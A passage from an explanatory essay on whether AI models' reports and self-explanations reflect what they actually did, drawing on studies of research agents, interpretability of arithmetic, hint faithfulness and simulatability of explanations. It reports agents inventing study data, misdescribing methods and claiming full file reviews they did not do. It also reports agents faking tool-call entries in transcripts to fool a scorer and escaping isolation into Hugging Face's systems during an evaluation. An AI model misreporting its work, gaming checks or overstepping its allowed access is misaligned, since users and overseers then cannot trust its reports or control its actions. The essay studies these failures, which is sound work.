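An agent can also run real code on invented data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight combinations of models and agent software. For one task, an agent running MiniMax-M3 carried out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. When it tried to retrieve one study's numbers, its web tool returned a message saying that they were in image-based tables it could not read, and that it could not make them up. The agent then wrote its own numbers into the script. Comments in the code describe "reconstructing" average weight gains from an assumed starting value. The program pooled these figures with the rest and returned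 an effect of −2.55 at the 15 percent dose, with a p-value of 0.047.

Here the report matches what ran. Anyone who reruns the script should get −2.55 again and can trace the number to a real calculation. The p-value is just under the usual 5 percent cut-off. But the calculation used some inputs that nobody measured. Fei and colleagues call the case borderline, since other inputs were genuine and the agent labelled the step a reconstruction. A reader who saw only the effect size and its p-value would not know the step was a reconstruction.

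Another of their cases is closer to the survey example. An agent running GPT-5 mini studied whether removing half the connections in a small neural network saves energy. Its results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules for both the full and the reduced network, but its report gave about 596 for the reduced one. No program had produced that number. The agent had halved 1,191.4 in the text, assuming that half the connections would need half the energy. The report then concluded that removing connections saves energy, which the results file contradicted.

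A third agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, invented part of its method in a report comparing two historical texts. The report described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code contains about twenty scores that the agent itself had assigned, but no such catalogue. A language model that graded the work gave it full marks.

The stronger systems rarely invented results. Each system attempted 100 tasks, and Fei and colleagues found invented metrics, tables or charts in three attempts each by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 by Qwen3.7-Max. Misdescribed methods were common in every system; across all attempts, the code differed from the method the agent claimed to have used 72.1 percent of the time. In 60.5 percent of attempts, the report contained claims that nobody could trace to the code or logs.

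These rates should be read with some caution. An attempt counted if the failure appeared in it even once, and the attempts averaged 92 steps. An AI judge did most of the labelling. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 attempts, but the study doesn't report how well it did on each type of failure.

Even so, the pattern fits what Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Capable agents seldom make up a result outright, but they often describe doing something different from what they did. Inaccurate descriptions are the greater problem for someone who asks a model how it got a number, because the model can give a false explanation of a real result.

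### Work left undone and reported as done

A statistic can also be wrong because it covers less than the report claims. If a folder holds customer survey responses in ten files and the model reads only seven, it may calculate the average for those seven correctly but report it as the average for all customers.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents claim to have reviewed more than they did. The tasks involve reviewing files rather than calculating statistics, but the claims are about the agents' own actions, which were logged. Agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, check a set of mathematical proofs, or inspect code for bugs. They also had to report how they had scoped the review. All the files for a task fit into each model's input at once, so agents didn't need to skip any.

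Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent wrote that it had reviewed everything. In 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6 percent it wrote that the review was partial. The researchers class the first two outcomes as misleading. All twelve models gave misleading reports in most of their incomplete runs, from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

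The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 76.8 percent, but their users at least knew that part of the work remained.

The rates would probably be lower on easier work. The researchers used only five scenarios and deliberately made them demanding, because smaller collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between models. A language model judged whether each final response claimed full coverage, but the count of files read came directly from the logs.

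Transluce's hypothesis about discarded reasoning does little to explain these results. When the agent wrote its final response, its input included the record of which files it had opened. Having the record in the input is therefore not enough to make the report accurate.

Smyth and colleagues recount a different explanation that OpenAI gave for o3. During training, graders rewarded attempts that looked successful, whether or not the model had done what it claimed. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change but were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. The change may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are merely long.

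### Whether to call it fabrication or lying

"Fabrication" can mean only that a reported number or action has no basis, and the catalogue of 44 passages fits that sense. Among human researchers, the word usually implies that someone knowingly made up data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use this second sense. They treat fabrication as a matter of intent, which calls for sanctions, and misattribution as a matter of poor record-keeping, which calls for better tools. They labelled the six numbers without a source "not found" rather than fabricated, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

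Intent is not always so easy to classify, though. A model might invent a number to complete a sentence, without anything like a plan. It might also misuse real numbers in a way that looks deliberate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention *InnovationEval*, a 2026 study by Owen for the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Every number in such a report is genuine and comes from the right experiment, so a search for fabrication or misattribution would find nothing wrong.

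Lying requires more than a false statement. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, Claude's developer, describes an honest model as one that generates text "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". By that standard, whether o3 lied about running code depends on what information it had and used when it wrote the claim. A person who says "I ran the program" normally remembers whether they did, but if the discarded reasoning explains o3's answers, the model may have had no record of whether it ran the code.

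Missing information is a weaker explanation for the agents that claimed to have read every file, since the log was in their input. But text in a model's input doesn't necessarily influence what it writes. Conversely, Eftekharizadeh's experiments illustrate that an expert hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false claims of completion. Graders may have preferred confident reports to candid ones, so that training favoured the appearance of success. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Neither explanation requires an intent to deceive, and the study did not test them.

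Some of the reports don't seem intended to mislead, because they include evidence against their own claims. In the study by Fei and colleagues, one agent wrote in its abstract that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4 percent. In the review section of the same document, it wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but it left the abstract unchanged. Fei and colleagues saw this failure to act on a known flaw in 82.5 percent of attempts, more often than any other failure.

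In other cases there is stronger evidence that the misreporting was deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a security evaluation. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, which Smyth and colleagues cite, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are entries recording actions the agent had not taken. Altering a record because somebody is going to inspect it can fairly be called deception. The faked entries also mean that a log is good evidence of what ran only if the agent could not write to it.

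## Does a model know how it did a calculation?

A log can show whether an agent ran a program or opened a file. When a model writes a number directly, there is no log of the calculation because it takes place entirely in the network's activations. Researchers have to find out what the network did before they can judge the model's account of it. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published an attempt to work out how a model did a simple sum.

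### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given 36 + 59, it wrote 95 without showing any working. The team identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that each respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as a number ending in 9. The features formed paths that worked on different parts of the answer at the same time.

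One path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. Another path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path is enough alone, because the estimate is imprecise and many numbers end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be a few units out, since 91 or 98 would also lead to 95.

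In school, children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9. The researchers found no carried 1 in Haiku, which got the 9 in 95 from the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model, in the same conversation, how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the method it described.

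Its reply is partly right. The model did combine the last digits, and it has memorised the same table of one-digit sums that children learn. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to the carry or the separate sum of the tens. Redoing the sum would not show that the explanation is false, because the school method also gives 95.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It had to learn to do addition without such guidance, and training produced whatever internal method gave the right digits. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the method.

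### How the researchers traced the sum

The individual neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of the network. It imitates the MLP layers, which transform information at each position in the text, but uses features that people can label more easily. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

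An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features led to a particular output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. An arrow from one node to another shows how strongly the first raised or lowered the value of the second. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

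The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real network. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time in Haiku itself and recording the effect on the rest of the calculation.

| Features suppressed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | The model wrote 98; the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact |
| Number ends in 9 | The model wrote 91 |
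| 6 and 9 looked up together | The answers spread over a range of about five |
| Numbers near 30 and near 59 | The estimate weakened; the last-digit path stayed intact |

The 98 is what the model should write if it treats the last digits as 9 and 9, which add up to 18. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have left 6 and 6 and produced 92, but the model wrote 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise interpreting such number patterns cautiously. The 98 wouldn't rule out the school method anyway, since 39 + 59 is also 98. The other features provide better evidence for separate paths, because the researchers could disrupt either the last digit or the estimate without much effect on the other.

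The features for 6 and 9 also appeared in text where nobody had asked for a sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. It combined the 6 with the 9 from 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the features for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. So a figure that looks like a remembered fact may have been calculated by addition, and a user who asks where it came from cannot tell whether the model recalled it or calculated it.

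The method misses a good deal. The substitute reproduced Haiku's activations with an error of 21.7 percent, and what it misses appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence the answer but have no explanation. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku answers B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

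Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic says that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. The interventions are good evidence that the paths for size and last digit exist and affect the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else affects it. A carry could still be hidden in the part of the calculation that the graph doesn't explain.

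### Other accounts of arithmetic inside models

Most other groups, studying different models with different tools, also found something unlike the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which anyone can download and inspect. For 226 − 68, they found a neuron that responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and makes every number in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to the remainder after division by some number, or to a pattern of digits. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them together make 158 the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the behaviour.

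Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly on a helix. Each number has a position along a line, which gives its size, and a position on several circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circles work like the dials of a clock, and to add two numbers the model in effect adds their angles. For 36 + 59, the dials would turn as follows:

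| Numbers per full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | A last digit of 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

In exact arithmetic, the last dial would be enough. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the answer. On the dial for last digits, they are 36° apart. The slow dial therefore gives the approximate size and the faster ones help to fix the exact number, much like the paths in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with both earlier studies, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, don't fit on any dial. In the models where Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, it explained addition well, but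 a generic statistical summary of the activations did better on three other tasks, including division and multiplication by 1.5.

Studies from 2026 have extended this work to other models and formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as bare sums, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons did the arithmetic in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. So if a model shows a few lines of Python and then a result, but no software ran the code, the result probably came from the same neurons that would have answered the bare sum, even if it looks like a program's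 output.

A newer model does something closer to carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs to account for carries from columns it has not yet written. In a smaller example, 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11 from left to right. The pressure on the hundreds column from the digits to its right is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the correct carry of 1, and the answer is 651.

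Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with this quantity, as though the model held an estimate of 1.51 rather than a carry of exactly 1. They propose that the estimate is noisy, so errors are most likely when the true value is near a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, for instance, a little noise would produce a carry of 1 instead of 0, and the digit would be one too high. These off-by-one errors are in fact common.

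"I carried the 1" would therefore be a better description of Qwen3-4B than of Haiku, though still a simplified one. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone how faithful it is, because that depends on which model wrote it. These findings may not hold for the largest commercial models of 2026, whose internals these studies did not examine. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

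A model's activations may contain more information about a calculation than its answer shows. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes, which are simple programs that read one quantity from a network's activations. On sums of three-digit numbers, their probes could recover both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. A similarly built detector predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model was right. So when a model gets a sum wrong, its activations may contain signs of the error that are missing from its confident explanation.

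But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that closely tracked which wrong option the supposed expert had recommended (R² = 0.95), and altering that pattern had a large effect on the explanation's next word. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the new pattern no longer corresponded to the recommendation. Altering it still reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence that the explanation drew on the expert's advice had nothing to do with the advice. Similarly, decoding a carry or a correct answer from the activations does not by itself show that the model uses it.

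### Does written reasoning close the gap?

Haiku gave 95 first and explained it later. If it had written out the steps before answering, those steps would have been part of its input, and it might actually have used the carry. An obvious remedy is to ask for the working first.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this with harder problems. One required Haiku to find the square root of 0.64 as a step towards the answer. It wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64 to get this, so its written reasoning was faithful. Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They think the model was guessing, but their method is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

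In a third version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, so the calculation did not independently confirm the user's answer, although it appears to.

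Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning for the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. The reasoning for the square root still reached the correct result, though with some second-guessing.

A reader who checked this step with a calculator could have been misled. If 23423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the reader might have concluded that the model had computed the cosine and rounded it. The other suggested answers show that the match was luck. A correct intermediate figure is therefore not enough to establish that the model calculated it.

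The cosine example is artificial, and the researchers chose it because they had a good idea of what they would find. Their method also can't explain why the model attended to the suggestion. The example does show that the order of the text can be misleading, since a step written before the answer may depend on an answer the model has already been given. Written reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. When Haiku completes the expression (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, it works out the 9 internally and uses it in the multiplication, but the 9 doesn't appear in the text.

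### How often models mention a hint

Few researchers can trace activations for every answer, but anyone can add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they put worked examples before the question, arranged so that the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to answer A, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer instead.

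Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

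Eftekharizadeh's more recent experiments, from September 2026, are related to these tests, but they examine explanations that a model gives after its answer. No model credited the expert's recommendation in more than 6.4 percent of its explanations.

The gap between Eftekharizadeh's 6.4 percent and Anthropic's 25 and 39 percent doesn't show that reasoning written before the answer is several times more honest. Eftekharizadeh's models are much smaller, the hints differ, and the explanation had to continue from the word "Because". In both sets of experiments, models often failed to mention a strong influence on the answer, whether they wrote before or after giving the answer.

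None of these questions asked for a calculation like the one in the customer survey. A hint also lets the model skip work that it may not need to write down anyway, and written reasoning is probably more dependable when a model can't do the task without it. The cosine case is the closest numerical parallel. If a user writes "I think it's about 60%, can you check?", the 60% is a hint, and the model's working may have started from it.

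### Accounting for an answer the model did not choose

If a model builds its explanation only from the visible text, it should also explain an answer that somebody else wrote into its reply. Researchers can test this by prefilling, which means writing part of the model's reply themselves. In the next turn, the inserted words appear in the input as the model's own.

Jack Lindsey, who led the study of addition, used this technique in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, he asked the model for a word that came to mind on reading a sentence about a crooked painting, and prefilled its answer with the unrelated word "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the word an accident. When he repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier text, the model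 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

The visible conversation was the same both times, so the difference must come from the altered activations. This counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's argument, that an explanation can't draw on the earlier computation at all. In at least some models, earlier activations affect the answer when the model is asked what it meant to say. The effect was far from reliable, though, and the reasons the model gave for "bread" were made up even though its answer drew on its earlier state.

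Lindsey's experiment used words, not numbers. Eftekharizadeh also assigned answers to models and then asked "Why did you choose (X)?" in the part of the study that looked inside the networks, but those answers were letters that stood for options. Neither experiment shows what a model would do with a figure it had not produced.

In a numerical version, a researcher might prefill the wrong answer 85 for 36 + 59 and ask the model how it got there. If the model describes a calculation that leads to 85, it is explaining a number it never computed. If it says that 85 was a mistake, it may just have done the sum again. Prefilling the correct answer avoids this problem, but then an account of carrying the 1 would sound equally good whether or not the model had done the sum. An estimate with no single correct value, such as a risk score, would make a better test, because the model couldn't reject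 the score just by recalculating it.

### Whether the question was fair

One could object that Haiku and the researchers understood the question differently. "How did you get that?" can mean "which process took place in you?", but in a conversation about sums it often means "how does one get that?". A teacher who asks it wants to see a valid method. If Haiku understood the question this way, it gave a good answer, and the researchers were judging that answer as a reply to a different question.

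Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model lacked insight into its own capability from one short exchange, in which they had asked for a brief reply. Anthropic's summary even describes Claude as apparently "unaware" of its strategies. A single conventional answer can't establish that much. The researchers could have asked whether the model had estimated the size of the sum separately, or told it that they wanted its internal process rather than the textbook method. If the model had still said it carried the 1, the evidence for their conclusion would be stronger.

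The objection is weaker for the cosine problem, where the model presented a particular figure as a step in its own calculation rather than explaining how to find a cosine. In the version without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator. The objection also doesn't help a user who needs to know what happened. Haiku wrote "I added" and "carried the 1" in the first person and past tense, so a reader will naturally take that as a report. Even if the model meant it as a lesson in addition, the explanation doesn't show how it got 95.

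Another objection is that people do no better. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. No one gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position had played any part when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common beliefs about causes. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only heard about a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

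Anthropic suggests something similar about Haiku, whose explanation of its sum was the one an outsider would have given. The parallel is a good reason not to treat a false self-explanation as proof that language models are uniquely flawed or intend to deceive. But it doesn't make the explanation reliable, just as nobody would accept the shoppers' accounts as evidence about the stockings merely because such mistakes are human.

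The comparison is also weaker for arithmetic than for taste. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied judgments and choices, whose causes people may never have noticed. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by going to 96 and taking away 1 can usually say so, because they were aware of reaching 96. They could not explain how they knew that 6 and 9 make 15 any better than Haiku could, but few people need that explanation. An accountant who has to justify a total will normally show the working, and an auditor will check the entries without asking how the accountant was thinking.

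Developers might be able to train models to describe their own calculations more accurately, which is the aim of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Without such training, a model's explanation of how it did a sum internally is best read as a description of how such sums are usually done.

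## Do explanations of predictions and scores match how the model decided?

When a model explains a sum, it can describe the standard method that schools teach. A judgement has no standard method. Suppose the company from the survey gives a model one customer's record and asks how likely she is to cancel her contract. The model outputs 70 percent and, when asked why, gives two reasons: she has complained twice, and her contract ends next month. Another model could reach 70 percent from her age and low spending, and no rule of arithmetic would make either model wrong.

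The explanation can still be false. If the complaints pushed the score up, the model should give a lower score to an otherwise identical customer who never complained. If it doesn't, the complaints probably weren't a reason for the score, even if unhappy customers do often leave.

### Stated rules and actual predictions

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 very simple prediction tasks. Each task had 60 labelled points with two coordinates each, and the labels formed a pattern such as a circle, a spiral or a checkerboard. The model had to label more points without running code and state the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied and compared it with the true pattern.

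| Number of tasks | Did the predictions fit the pattern? | Did the stated rule fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | No |

This compares the stated rule with the data, not with the model's predictions, so it doesn't quite test faithfulness. The four tasks in the middle row come closest to doing so. If the model labels most points correctly but states a rule that puts the boundary elsewhere, it is very unlikely to have used that rule. In the other ten failures, the model may have stated a bad rule and followed it, which would make the explanation faithful. Garnelo and Czarnecki write that the model stated rules its predictions did not follow, but the table doesn't show how often this happened.

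The six successful explanations could also be unfaithful. In a related experiment on the same 20 patterns, the researchers compared the model's labels with those of 252 versions of conventional prediction methods. The closest match, at 91.6 percent of points, was a Gaussian process, which gives a new point a label similar to those of nearby examples. A method that copies the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0 percent. If the examples form a circle, copying from neighbours produces a roughly circular boundary without using a centre or a radius. If the model worked this way, the explanation "points within two units of the centre are blue" could describe its results correctly but not how it produced them.

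The resemblance is only suggestive, because any two methods that get a pattern roughly right will agree on most points. Garnelo and Czarnecki had no access to the model's activations and make no claim about its internal mechanism. On real tables, which usually have many more columns, the resemblance disappeared, and none of the 252 versions agreed with the model on more than 64.8 percent of predictions. The model's accuracy also fell as the researchers added columns. With 16 or more, it was usually no better than always choosing the most common answer, so a neat rule offered as the reason for such a prediction may describe something close to a guess.

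A prediction can also come from memory. Garnelo and Czarnecki took some well-known datasets and removed every example of one class from the prompt. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a missing class, and all the conventional methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements that textbooks have reprinted for decades. The researchers did not ask Claude to explain those answers, but an explanation based on petal length would have sounded sensible even if the labels came from memory.

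### Which way each feature pushes the score

Most explanations of a score list a few features and whether each one raised or lowered the score, rather than giving a complete rule. Researchers can check such an explanation by measuring each feature's contribution with SHAP values, the attribution values that Lukassen and colleagues gave their models.

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by adding them one at a time, in different orders. Suppose a model gives a typical company a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy and a company with high debt and low profit a 50 percent chance. With only the high debt filled in, the model gives 35 percent, and with only the low profit, 30 percent. Debt therefore adds 15 points if it goes in first (35 − 20) and 20 points if it goes in second (50 − 30). Its SHAP value is the average, 17.5 points. The same calculation gives 12.5 points for profit, and the two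 values add up to the 30 points between 20 and 50 percent.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) estimated SHAP values for four small open models. The models read rows from three financial tables and gave the probability that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or an employee's securities licence would expire. In a separate prompt, the researchers named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact would be positive, negative or neutral. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the direction in the SHAP values. In a second version, the model also had to give a brief reason.

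| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when the model also gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Picking one of the three answers at random would be right about 33 percent of the time. The tables had only 47 numerical features in total, so Gemma is the only model that clearly did better than guessing. Some of the mistakes involved the features with the largest effect on the predictions.

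AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from the names of the features. A word like "profit" sounds positive however the model uses the number. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, because the researchers asked what impact a feature would have on "the classification task" without showing a row of data or a prediction to explain. A model could reasonably have answered about companies in general. That would be a substantive explanation, but the researchers graded it as a method explanation.

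The predictions were also poor. On the licence table, two of the four models ranked employees worse than chance. The study is reasonable evidence that small models can't report which way a feature moves their predictions when asked about it in the abstract. It is weaker evidence about whether a larger model can explain a particular score.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, whose positive result was cited earlier in reply to Sarkar, tested much larger models' explanations of particular cases. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will decide in a similar case.

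In one task, a language model gets a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, in this study another language model, gets the same description and the answer. It then gets a description of a second patient, who differs in one or two respects, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Both predictions are then checked against the first model's actual answer for the second patient.

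Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets were tables on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas in which a car has to hit one group of people or another. Five language models acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their results. Both cases in each table pair came from the dataset, so the observers did not have to reason about medically impossible patients.

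They called their measure normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28. Out of 100 predictions, the observers now get 18 wrong instead of 25, which is 28 percent fewer errors. Because the increase is divided by the room for improvement, the same seven points produce a larger gain when accuracy is already high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.97 would be a gain of 0.70. A gain of 1 means that observers with the explanation are always right, 0 means that their accuracy stays the same, and a negative value means that the explanation makes their predictions worse.

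All 18 models had a gain, ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. In absolute terms, the explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they removed about a third of the observers' errors.

An explanation could improve the observer's predictions without containing any self-knowledge, though. If the model writes that chest pain is a sign of heart disease, the explanation may help only by reminding the observer of a medical fact. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

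| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages come from unrounded figures.)

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Some of that information may come from written reasoning still in the model's context, but the Gemma models also had an advantage, and they don't reason at length before answering.

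The advantage is real but small. Another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit, although that model had no access to the decision. Any capable model could therefore have written most of what made the explanations useful. The rest could come from the model's general tendencies rather than from looking back at a particular computation. For example, a model that generally gives a lot of weight to chest pain might mention it in its explanations and also use it in its next prediction.

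Depending on the model, between 5.8 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1 percent (Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model) of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

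Models did not usually give misleading explanations to hide a bias, though that example might suggest they did. In the income task, explanations were more often misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation. Changing race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features.

The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8 percent, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0 percent. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations either made no difference to predictions or made them worse. The gain rose with model size among the Qwen models, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial ones.

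A model that gives different answers to the same question cannot get a perfect score. The researchers ran questions repeatedly and estimated that the gain for Qwen3-32B could not exceed 77.8 percent, however good its explanations were. Its actual gain was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The study only tested choices between two options. An observer who can predict whether the model would say the customer is at risk of leaving may still be unable to predict whether it would put that risk at 70 percent or 55. The study also used language models in place of human observers, and people might use the explanations differently.

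### The point at which the answer would change

Customers, patients and loan applicants often want to know what would have led to a different decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell them. It came a year before the other study and shares some of its authors, but its result is much less favourable.

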